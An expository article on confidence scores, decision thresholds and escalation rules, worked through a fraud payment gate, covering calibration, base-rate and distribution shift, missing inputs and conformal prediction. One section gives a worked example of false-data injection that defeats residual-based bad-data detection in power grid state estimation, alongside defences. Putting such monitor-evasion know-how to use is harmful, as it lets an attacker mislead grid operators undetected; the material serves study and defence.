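# Confidence scores, decision thresholds and escalation rules under compromised inputs and degraded visibility

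## What scores, thresholds and escalation rules assume

Many automated systems give each output a *confidence score*, a number meant to estimate how likely the output is to be right, and use it to decide which cases to handle alone. A bank's fraud model scores a card payment and lets it through if the score is high enough. A program that reads medical scans passes the doubtful ones to a radiologist. The score at which the system switches from one action to another is its *decision threshold*. An *escalation rule* determines which cases go to a person or a stronger system, and what happens to them while they wait. Researchers study such systems under the names selective prediction, classification with a reject option and learning to defer, and the theory goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

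A system computes its confidence score from the same inputs as its decision, so if those inputs are damaged, missing or forged, the score that should warn of the problem is also based on bad data. Whether scores, thresholds and escalation rules can still work under such conditions depends on what they assume under ordinary ones.

For example, a payment gate gives each payment a score *s*, the probability that the payment is legitimate. Passing a fraudulent payment costs 100, sending any payment to a human reviewer costs 5, and passing a legitimate payment costs nothing.

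### Calibration, coverage and selective error

A score can guide a decision only if the number means something, and the usual requirement is *calibration*: of the cases scored 0.9, about 90% should turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, stated the ideal as a condition on every score *p* between 0 and 1: among predictions with confidence *p*, the probability of being correct equals *p*. No finite sample can test this exactly, since a continuous score hardly ever takes the same value twice. Practitioners therefore sort cases into bins of similar score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct outcomes. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

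ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average score|

Twenty payments are enough to work it out by hand. For a yes/no score like the gate's, "share correct" means the share of payments in the bin that were legitimate.

| Payments | Score *s* | Legitimate | Share legitimate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
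| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | | 12 | | | ECE = 0.14 |

Suppose the gate passes every payment scored 0.95 or more. It then decides ten of the twenty payments alone, so its *coverage* is 50%. One of those ten is fraudulent, so the *selective error*, the error rate among the cases the system decides alone, is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raises coverage to 75% and selective error to 20%, because three of the fifteen payments it then passes are fraudulent.

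Real systems also trade coverage for accuracy. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from Fastino Labs that returns a probability for each of several offered answers. On a sample from a third-party public leaderboard, the model was right 81.5% of the time when it answered everything. Keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 left 68% of them, of which 95.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 0.9 left 56%, of which 97.4% were right.

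ECE depends on both the sample and the definition used. One fraud among ten payments scored 0.98 does not prove that the scores are wrong, because perfectly calibrated scores would yield at least one fraud in about 18% of such samples. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the figure always comes from a sample. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes both the yes/no version and one that bins each case by the score of whichever class the model predicts. In the second version, payments scored 0.20 count as fraud predictions with confidence 0.80, so they share a bin with the payments scored 0.80. Eight of these ten predictions are right, the two gaps cancel, and the ECE of the same twenty payments falls from 0.14 to 0.04.

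*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the user has to choose the bins, and that a single wildly wrong prediction may hardly change the total. Averaging can also hide worse calibration on a whole subject. The Fastino model, for example, had an ECE of 2.0% over all questions but 7.5% on knowledge questions. For uses where the worst case matters, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

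A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. On a standard set of small images, Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Their preferred fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number that the developer fits on held-out data. They assumed that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. Nearly all the ways a score can fail in service involve a violation of that assumption.

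### The cost-based threshold

Where should the threshold lie? If the gate passes a payment with score *s*, the payment is fraudulent with probability 1 − *s*, and the expected cost is 100(1 − *s*). A review costs 5 whatever the payment turns out to be. Passing is the cheaper action, or at least no dearer, when

100(1 − *s*) ≤ 5, that is, when *s* ≥ 0.95.

This is *Chow's rule*, in which the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If *c* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, here 5/100, the threshold is 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-sided form, in which a system answers "yes" above 1 − *c*, answers "no" below *c* and declines to answer in between. The payment gate uses only the upper threshold because it never refuses a payment by itself.

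The 2020 paper on rejection observes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability falls. A gate that reports 0.96 for a payment whose true probability is 0.999 therefore still makes the right decision, provided both values are above the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets a stricter condition than the decision needs, holding that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

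In the twenty-payment example, the largest calibration gaps, of 0.20, do no harm, because payments scored 0.80 but legitimate only 60% of the time go to review on either figure. All the harm comes from the smallest gap. Payments scored 0.98 appear to cost 2 each to pass, but at the observed rate of 90% legitimate they cost 10 each, twice the cost of a review. If reviewers catch every fraud, the gate costs 150 for the sample (one fraud at 100 and ten reviews at 5 each), whereas sending all twenty payments to review would have cost 100. Most of the measured calibration error was therefore irrelevant to the decision, but the rest was enough to make automation cost more than reviewing everything. An operator who watches only a single ECE figure cannot tell these errors apart. Calibration matters most near and above the threshold, where fraud is rare and errors are slow to show.

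### The four parts of an escalation rule

A threshold determines when the gate should not act alone, and the escalation rule specifies what happens next. The rule consists of a trigger that selects cases, a route to a reviewer, a reviewer with limited time, and a default action that applies while a case waits.

The payment gate defers a decision when *s* < 0.95. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish deferral, in which the application applies a threshold after the model has answered, from abstention, in which the model is trained to give "I don't know" as one of its possible answers. Operators can change a deferral threshold in a minute, but they have to retrain the model to change abstention. Both methods assume that no input is missing or falsified and that the scores are calibrated for current data. A *distribution shift*, a difference between the calibration data and the data the system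 now receives, breaks the second assumption, and a change in the fraud rate is enough to cause one.

In fraud work the second condition is hard even to check. Disputes and chargebacks take time to arrive, and some outcomes never arrive because, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes, a purchase can be found fraudulent only if nobody declines it. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that no record of the past can guarantee a limit on today's error without some assumption about how fast fraud can change. Suppose the payments that the gate passes today, whose outcomes are still unknown, are either all legitimate or all fraudulent. The scores, the past audits and the outcomes already received are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them makes the same decision, yet the error rate is zero in the first case and 100% in the second.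 Few operators will worry about the all-fraud case itself, but it shows that the assumption has to come from outside the data. Deng adds that movements in the current scores cannot supply it either.

Escalation rules often give too little thought to who should receive a case. The simplest systems use only the model's confidence and send doubtful cases to whoever is free, but that person may find a case even harder than the model did. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative in which the system also estimates each reviewer's chance of being right. If reviewers have unlimited time and all errors are equally costly, the best rule is to give each case to whichever of the model and the available experts is most likely to be right. When time is limited, this rule fails because the best analyst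 would receive everything. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* proposes giving that analyst only the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong. Alves and colleagues built a system that assigns cases within each analyst's daily limit, and it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. Their nine fraud analysts were simulated, so the result is better evidence for the principle than for the exact figure. All such methods assume that the system's estimates of its reviewers are still accurate.

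Chow's rule assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they miss a share *m* of the frauds sent to them but never stop a legitimate payment. A review then costs 5 + 100*m*(1 − *s*), and passing the payment is the better choice when *s* ≥ 1 − 0.05/(1 − *m*). If a reviewer misses half the frauds, the proper threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. A reviewer who misses nearly all of them is not worth consulting. Reviewers therefore need better evidence than the model had. If their screens show the same forged address that misled the model, *m* is close to one, and even a well-staffed team will miss nearly all the frauds.

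Escalation also assumes that a reviewer is available. Teams have nights and days off, and a burst of low scores can overload them just when the model is least reliable. Alves and colleagues point out that some methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so the model may not learn to decide the cases it would hand over. If no reviewer is available, it has to decide those cases anyway.

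While a case waits, some default applies to it, even if nobody chose one. The gate may hold the payment, causing delays and lost customers that the figure of 5 leaves out. It may instead release the payment after a time limit. A payment scored 0.60 then goes out at an expected cost of 40, and the system is no longer applying its threshold of 0.95. Either default is tolerable if someone notices that the queue has stopped moving, so the rule depends on failures leaving a trace. A *silent failure* produces no error, no alarm and no visible change in the scores, so it never sets off the trigger on which the other three parts depend.

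### Four kinds of trouble

A *compromised input* is one that is damaged, missing or altered by an attacker. *Degraded visibility* is the loss of sensor data, logs or alarms that a system uses to monitor its surroundings or that operators use to monitor the system. The terms overlap, since a camera that goes dark is both a missing input and a loss of visibility, but it helps to distinguish four kinds of problem because they violate different assumptions.

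Inputs can degrade without anyone intending it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle in dense fog or heavy rain, where a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate can prompt the vehicle to slow down or stop. This depends largely on the estimate being well calibrated for those conditions. A developer who calibrated the scores in clear weather has no particular reason to trust them in fog, and Rabanser warns that under such shifts the abstention rule may either trigger far too often or accept cases unlike anything in the model's training data.

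Software tends to fill in missing inputs. When the clip that measures blood oxygen slips off a patient's finger, a monitoring program may carry the last good reading forward. The score it then computes looks ordinary because it uses a reading that was ordinary when it was taken.

Deliberate alteration differs because somebody chooses which cases arrive. A thief with a list of stolen cards can try small purchases until he learns which ones are approved, then make the rest resemble them. Calibration describes averages over the normal mix of cases. Even if only 2% of payments scored 0.98 are fraudulent in an ordinary month, that rate can't be relied on in a month when the thief can get a score of 0.98 at will.

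Losing logs or alarms can make the system unsafe even if the scores remain correct. Suppose the program that forwards chargeback reports to the fraud team stops running. The gate keeps scoring payments as before, and the team's dashboard shows no new fraud, just as it would in a month without fraud.

### What "valid" can mean

When engineers say that scores are valid, or no longer valid, they can mean at least four things: the scores are calibrated, they rank cases correctly, they lead to the decisions with the smallest losses, or they carry a mathematical guarantee. Medical statisticians already distinguish several of these. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that developers focus on discrimination (whether the model ranks patients correctly), calibration and clinical utility, and report a measure of each.

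A score can be calibrated without distinguishing legitimate payments from fraudulent ones. If 98% of payments are legitimate and the gate gives every payment a score of 0.98, its ECE is zero, but it passes every fraud, at an average cost of 2 per payment. A gate that could identify the frauds would send only those to review, at an average cost of 0.10. Scores can also rank payments perfectly but be poorly calibrated. Halving a perfectly ranked set of scores keeps their order, but none of them then reaches 0.95, so every payment goes to review.

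Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how much calibration and ranking differ in practice. They compared each model with an ideal that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. In the table of twenty payments, twelve of which are legitimate, an ideal order would allow a coverage of 60% without error, whereas the gate has a selective error of 10% at a coverage of only 50%. Recalibration that only stretches or squeezes the scale cannot close this gap, because it leaves the cases in the same order. In their experiments on images, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging several independently trained networks, which does reorder the cases, narrowed it most. Both calibration and ranking typically worsen under distribution shift, so an operator who recalibrates after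 a shift may restore calibration without restoring the ranking. This comparison holds coverage fixed. In a gate with a fixed threshold of 0.95, recalibration moves payments across the threshold, which changes coverage and selective error.

Calibrated, well-ranked scores can still lead to needlessly expensive decisions, because the threshold depends on estimated costs. If a missed fraud actually costs 250, the gate should pass only payments that score 0.98 or higher, and a threshold of 0.95 loses money even if the model is working correctly. Losses also vary between payments, so a policy can stay within its limit on the number of fraudulent payments passed while the losses are concentrated in a few large transactions. Deng therefore reports the share of fraudulent *value* that a policy passes alongside the share of fraudulent payments.

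*Conformal prediction*, which Rabanser's thesis reviews, returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the truth in at least, say, 95% of cases. (Writers on the method also call this percentage "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of cases a system decides alone.) The guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Useless answers can satisfy it, since a set containing both "legitimate" and "fraudulent" is never wrong. It also holds only on average over all cases. If the sets miss the truth for 5% of payments and the gate decides half of the payments alone, all the misses may be in that half, giving a selective error of 10%.

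Deng's own guarantee covers the automated decisions. The operator audits a random sample of payments, waits for the outcomes, computes a cautious upper estimate of the error rate for each candidate threshold, and adds an allowance for change that grows with the age of the evidence. The gate may automate decisions only where the sum stays within a limit. With a limit of 5%, evidence 30 days old on average and an allowance of 0.1 percentage points a day, the upper estimate from the audits can be at most 2%. In tests with simulated audits on three financial-crime datasets, with the allowance set to zero, the system automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases. Review work still came to 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%, because the same staff also audit automated cases. If the operator underestimates the pace of change, the guarantee weakens by a known amount. In the example above, if risk can rise by 0.2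 points a day, the 5% limit becomes 8%.

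## Proofs of how a fixed threshold goes wrong

A missed fraud costs 100 and a review costs 5, so the payment gate's threshold of 0.95 is the best one as long as its scores are true probabilities. The developer fitted those scores once, on past payments. Simple arithmetic shows how expensive the same threshold can become when conditions change, and which changes an operator could detect from the gate's own data.

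### A changed base rate

Suppose the developer calibrated the gate when 1% of payments were fraudulent, and fraud then rises to 10%. Nothing else changes, so fraudulent payments look as they always did, and so do legitimate ones. Bayes' rule then multiplies every payment's odds of fraud (the probability of fraud divided by the probability of legitimacy) by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

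new odds = old odds × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = old odds × 11

A payment scored 0.95 used to have fraud odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 11 gives 0.579, or a fraud probability of 0.37. Passing the payment now costs 37 on average, against 5 for a review. Reversing the calculation gives the right threshold. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.05 today had odds of 0.053 ÷ 11 = 0.0048 under the old base rate, which gives a score of about 0.995.

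Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved this correction for true probabilities, so it does not depend on the kind of model that produced the scores. For more than two classes, the rule is to multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to one.

The gate's selective error also rises by a factor of 11. Suppose the gate passes 98% of legitimate payments and 20% of frauds. When the base rate changes, the fraudulent share of the payments it passes rises from 0.2% to 2.2%. The share of all payments sent to review rises from 2.8% to 9.8%, which gives the reviewers more work. Until the chargebacks arrive, the longer review queue may be the only visible sign of trouble.

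An operator seldom knows the new base rate. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, shows how to estimate it from recent cases without labels. The procedure starts with the old rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data, using a network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the estimate averaged 14.7%. Correcting the outputs with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, while the true rate would have given 94.0%. Their statistical test for a changed base rate was also correct in every run. The error in the estimate matters more for a gate where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, but here it makes the gate more cautious, since a fraud rate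 of 14.7% instead of 10% would put the threshold at 0.997.

According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the procedure is guaranteed to reach the true rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated. Temperature scaling, the fix that Guo and colleagues preferred, may not be enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that it left a systematic bias in the average predicted share of each class, even on images from the same distribution as the calibration data. Where the rate can't be determined, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes choosing among classifiers by their average cost over a range of plausible rates. Saerens and colleagues mention a more cautious option, which is to use the decision rule for the least favourable rate.

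All of this assumes that only the proportions of the classes have changed, which is called *label shift*. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider this reasonable in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic brings more patients, but each has much the same symptoms as before. Even the best possible predictor needs the correction. In their simulation, the shares of three classes moved from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, and conformal prediction sets built on the optimal rule contained the true class less often than they were designed to until the calibration data were reweighted. Fraud fits the assumption less well. When fraud jumps from 1% to 10% of payments, the cause is probably a new group using a new method, and rarely ten times as much of the same fraud. For payments that resemble the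 new method, a factor of 11 may be much too small.

### Distorted scores

A changed base rate multiplies all the odds by the same number, which leaves the payments in the same order, so a new threshold repairs the gate completely. A new threshold also repairs any other distortion that keeps the order. If a faulty update squares every score, a gate with a threshold of 0.95 will make the same decisions as before once its threshold is changed to 0.9025. Elkan gives a real example in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of a case as independent within each class. Their probabilities tend to lie too close to 0 or 1, but their ranking tends to be right. He recommends finding a new threshold empirically, which requires labelled cases. A distortion that merges scores does more damage. If a program rounds every score above 0.9 up to 1, no threshold can separate a payment that should score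 0.91 from one that should score 0.99.

If the distortion changes the order, there may be no good threshold left to find. Suppose thieves have learned how to obtain a score of 0.99, and the next thousand payments look like this:

| Score | Payments | Frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.97 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 20 | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the gate passes all thousand payments with a selective error of 4.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 to reduce losses would increase the selective error to 5.2%, and raising it to 0.99 would increase it to 10%. If reviewers catch every fraud they see, the three thresholds cost 4,600, 5,100 and 6,000 respectively, while reviewing everything costs 5,000. The cheapest policy, at 3,600, is to review the payments scored 0.99 and pass all the others. No threshold can do this, because a threshold always passes the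 payments with the highest scores.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising a threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of cases is more accurate than the cases above it. This is because the accuracy of all cases above the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy of the band that the higher threshold removes and the accuracy of the cases it keeps. Removing the band therefore lowers accuracy only if the band is more accurate than the cases kept. Doku calls a band that violates the condition an *inversion zone*. In the table, the payments scored 0.97 form one, since 98% of them are legitimate and only 90% of those above them are. A correct ranking has no inversion zones, but some misranking is harmless as long as the cases above each band are at least as accurate on average.

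Doku describes the theorem as straightforward, and the more useful part of his preprint is about where inversion zones come from. He trained a model on early film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, tested it on later ones, and measured confidence by how many ratings the user and the film already had. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than withholding nothing. When he tested on entirely new users instead, withholding more always helped, and the error fell from 1.057 to 1.012. A count of past ratings measures how much data the model has, which matters for a new user, but not whether tastes have changed since. The differences are small and come from one modest dataset. Confidence based on the disagreement among five separately trained models did better on the later ratings,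 where the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 with only one slight reversal.

Hand-tuning is a simpler cause of some inversion zones. In one advertising dataset, hand-tuned confidence scores put sessions with a purchase rate of 9.31% in the lowest tier and sessions with a rate of 6.92% in the middle one. Training a model on the same seven features removed the inversion. Doku advises operators to look for inversion zones in held-out data before they switch on a gate. This check is easy, but data from before an attack contain no trace of it, so the thieves in the table would have passed.

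### A missing field

A missing input can produce a wrong score even when the model and its ranking of complete records are unchanged. Suppose one field of a payment record, such as the age of the customer's account, has a bad value in one payment out of five and a typical value in the rest. The probability of fraud is 0.30 for payments with a bad value and 0.02 for those with a typical one. When the field is empty, the software fills in the typical value, so the gate shows a score of 0.98 and passes the payment.

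The true probability of fraud depends on why the field is empty. If a faulty connection drops fields at random, a fifth of the empty fields would have held a bad value. The probability of fraud is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076, and the correct score is 0.924. If customers leave the field empty only when the value is bad, the probability of fraud is 0.30 and the correct score is 0.70. Passing the payment costs 7.6 on average in the first case and 30 in the second, although the gate's own figure implies a cost of 2.

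Even random loss can make the gate's decision wrong, since 7.6 is more than a review costs. In that case, the error occurs because the program fills in a single value for the missing field. If it instead averaged the fraud probability over all the values the field might have held, it would report 0.924, and the ordinary threshold would send the payment to a reviewer. Averaging does not help against selective loss, because the program would still use the usual mix of values and report 0.924 when the true probability is 0.70.

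Between these two cases, if a share *q* of the empty fields would have had bad values, the probability of fraud is 0.02 + 0.28*q*, and passing is the right decision only if *q* is below about 0.107. Since a fifth of all payments have a bad value, this requires bad values to go missing less than half as often as typical ones. It's hard to think of a reason why they would, and a thief who discovers that a blank field gets a score of 0.98 will leave it blank on purpose. In that case even a score of 0.70 may be too high, because the blank is itself evidence of fraud.

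Complete records give only weak evidence of whether the field is missing at random or selectively. Suppose 5% of payments lack the field. If the loss is random, 20% of the remaining records still contain a bad value. If only bad values disappear, the share drops to about 16%, but a real improvement in the customer base would produce the same drop. Outcomes for the incomplete payments distinguish the two cases quickly. Among fifty of them, an investigator should find about four frauds if the loss is random and about fifteen if it is selective. The developer can then treat "empty" as a separate value with its own fraud rate, which will be correct until the reasons for leaving the field empty change.

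### Identical scores in two different worlds

Could the investigator in the last example have relied on a clever enough analysis of inputs and scores, without finding out which payments were really fraudulent? Suppose the gate gives payments only two scores. In an ordinary month, 90% of payments score 0.98 and pass, 10% score 0.60 and go to review, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. The next month, the share scored 0.60 doubles. There are at least two possible explanations. It may be a holiday month, with more customers of the kind that always looked risky, who are no riskier than before. Or fraud may have become more common, while fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as they always did.

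| | Ordinary month | Holiday month | Fraud-wave month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of payments scored 0.98 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Fraud rate among them | 2% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Share of payments scored 0.60 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Fraud rate among them | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Fraud rate overall | 5.8% | 9.6% | 21.8% |

The last two columns have the same inputs and scores, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer for both months. Passing a payment scored 0.98 costs 2 in the holiday month, when the gate should keep passing payments, but 8.4 in the fraud-wave month, when it should stop. An alarm that reacts to changes in the scores would go off in both months but be useful only in the fraud-wave month. Deng's proof used a more extreme pair of cases, but the problem also arises when both explanations are ordinary.

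Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if that knowledge also fixes the probability of each label for each input. If it does not, two different labelling rules, A and B, can both fit everything known. A classifier that, wherever the rules disagree, chooses a class to which A gives a lower probability than B does will have a higher error under A than under B, even though the observable data are the same under both. Measuring accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier without them.

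More data of the same kind do not help. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a case in which a learner must choose between two features, one of which will keep predicting the label, and no amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data can show which. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for thresholds in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. For prediction sets that must contain the truth at a promised rate for each class separately, they show that two settings with identical inputs can require different thresholds. A rule that is safe in both settings has to return needlessly large sets in one of them. In a payment gate, a set containing both "legitimate" and "fraudulent" amounts to a review, so staying safe without labels means reviewing some payments unnecessarily.

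These are worst-case results, and every method that works without labels avoids them by assuming something about the shift. Garg and colleagues make this point about their own estimator, which did well on many standard benchmarks but must still fail on some shifts. How plausible the assumption is depends mainly on what caused the shift.

*Covariate shift* is the assumption behind the holiday month. The mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, and no input lies outside the range of the old data. This is credible when a shop opens in a new region or a hospital admits older patients. It fails when somebody deliberately changes how inputs relate to labels, as the thieves did when they learned how to score 0.99. Label shift, the assumption behind the fraud-wave month, is credible for an epidemic of a known disease and less so for a disease whose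 symptoms have changed. An operator who knows which of the two applies can calculate the new error rate. Garg and colleagues show that a method that is right under one assumption gives the wrong answer under the other.

A weaker assumption allows both kinds of change but limits their extent. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that a model's new performance can be worked out if only the labels and a few features shift. This assumption fits cases where an operator knows that one supplier or sensor has changed, but not cases where an attacker shapes the whole payment.

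Another option is to assume that the scores are still calibrated. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that the average confidence score is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy. They acknowledge that no real model is perfectly calibrated and treat the result as an approximation for small calibration errors. Two of the four authors work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software. For an operator who wants to know whether the scores can still be trusted, the argument is circular because it assumes that they can. In the fraud-wave month, the average score of the passed payments is still 0.98, which implies an error rate of 2% when the actual rate is 8.4%.

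The remaining option is to obtain labels, and Han and colleagues calculate how many are needed. Suppose the sets must contain the truth for at least 95% of legitimate payments and 95% of fraudulent ones, and the operator wants to be 95% sure of achieving both. Their audit procedure then needs at least 86 labelled examples of each class to set a useful threshold for it. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, an operator who samples at random has to investigate about 8,600 payments to find 86 frauds. Halving the tolerated error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels. A bank can afford this, but collecting the labels is slow if the outcomes take weeks to arrive.

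### Sensors that agree on a false reading

Engineers often rely on a different check, which compares several sensors with one another. If one fails, its reading no longer fits the rest. Power grid control rooms have long used this check, but in 2009 Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who controls enough meters can defeat it completely.

A control room cannot observe the whole state of the grid directly. It estimates the state, a list *x* of voltage angles at different points of the network, from a list *z* of meter readings. In the simplified linear model known as the DC model, the two are related by

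*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *e* is measurement noise and the matrix *H* describes how the lines connect and what each meter measures. The software picks the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best by least squares. It then computes the *residual*, the size of *z* − *Hx̂*, which measures how far the readings are from agreeing with one another. A residual above a set limit means that some reading is probably bad.

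Now suppose an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of numbers he likes. The altered readings *z* + *Hc* are what honest meters would have shown if the true state had been *x* + *c*. The estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the residual becomes the size of

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

exactly as before. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) uses the same form of attack as the starting point for its defence. Lowering the alarm limit achieves nothing, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

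For example, suppose three meters measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the true values are *x*₁ = 10 and *x*₂ = 4, so accurate meters read 10, 4 and 6. If the attacker changes only the first reading to 13, the readings are inconsistent, because 13 − 4 is not 6. The best fit is then *x*₁ = 12 and *x*₂ = 5, each reading differs from the fit by 1, and a strict enough limit triggers the alarm. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 9, the readings agree perfectly, so the alarm does not go off and the control room accepts 13 as the value of *x*₁.

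An attacker can evade the residual test by controlling any two of the three meters. With the second and third he can shift *x*₂, and with the first and second he can raise or lower both values together while the third reading stays the same. The residual tests whether the readings are consistent, which works against independent faults because broken meters rarely fail in a consistent way, but gives no protection against someone who can coordinate the errors. It may even do harm, since a monitor that compared the majority of the meters with the odd one out would identify the only uncompromised meter as faulty.

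The proof does not show how easy such an attack would be to carry out. The attacker must know enough about *H* to construct *Hc* and have access to the right meters. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014), a review, notes that the original work covered only the linear model and that later researchers extended the hidden attack to the more realistic non-linear one. *Impacts of Bad Data on the PMU based Line Outage Detection* (2015) describes a version with stricter practical limits, in which the attacker cannot alter generator readings and can change load readings only within certain ranges. These limits leave the attacker fewer false states to choose from, but a set of consistent false readings may still exist.

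Defenders can narrow the choice further by securing selected meters. In the three-meter example, protecting the first meter makes *x*₁ safe, but the attacker can still move *x*₂ by altering the other two. Protecting any two meters rules out every undetectable attack. In general, every nonzero *c* must change at least one protected reading, which takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknown values in the state. Because that means many meters on a large grid, *Graphical Methods for Defense* covers only the state values the operator considers most important. It looks for the cheapest set of meters whose protection makes undetectable changes to those values impossible.

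## Guarantees that survive limited corruption

Securing selected meters works because it limits what an attacker can change. Other guarantees assume similar limits. If an attacker alters no more than a stated number of records, or moves each input by no more than a stated distance, the error rate stays below a stated level. These guarantees usually make the answer less precise, and sometimes require more computing or more sensors.

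### Split conformal prediction with 99 cases

Most of this work builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe the common "split" version. With an error target of 10% and 99 labelled cases that the developer kept out of training, it has four steps:

1. Give each of the 99 cases a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly its true label fits the model's prediction. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
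2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and put each label at or below the cut-off into the set.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.80. If the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for fox, the nonconformity scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, and the set contains cat and dog. A gate that uses such sets can act alone when the set contains a single label and escalate otherwise.

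The guarantee needs only exchangeability. If the 99 old cases and the new one could equally well have arrived in any order, the new case's true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the scores, so it falls within the cut-off at least 90% of the time. The model can be poor, in which case the sets are large, but they still contain the truth at the promised rate. (In this section, "coverage" means that rate.)

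An attacker who alters the inputs of 5% of new cases breaks exchangeability for those cases. If the attacker picks them blindly, the other cases keep their 90% guarantee, and the overall guarantee falls to 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. If the attacker alters only cases whose prediction sets would have contained the truth, the overall figure can fall to 85%. An operator could restore 90% overall under a blind attack by setting the target at 94.7%, but the attacked cases would still have no guarantee. In Gendler and colleagues' experiments, ordinary prediction sets contained the truth for only 27% to 38% of attacked images.

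### Small changes to test inputs

Gendler and colleagues limited the attacker so that they could give a guarantee for the attacked cases themselves. In their *threat model*, the description of what an attacker can do, the calibration data are clean and the attacker can use any method to change a test image, but can move each image by a distance of at most δ. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a δ of 0.125 lets the attacker change every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by about half a level on the 0–255 brightness scale, or a single value by 32 levels.

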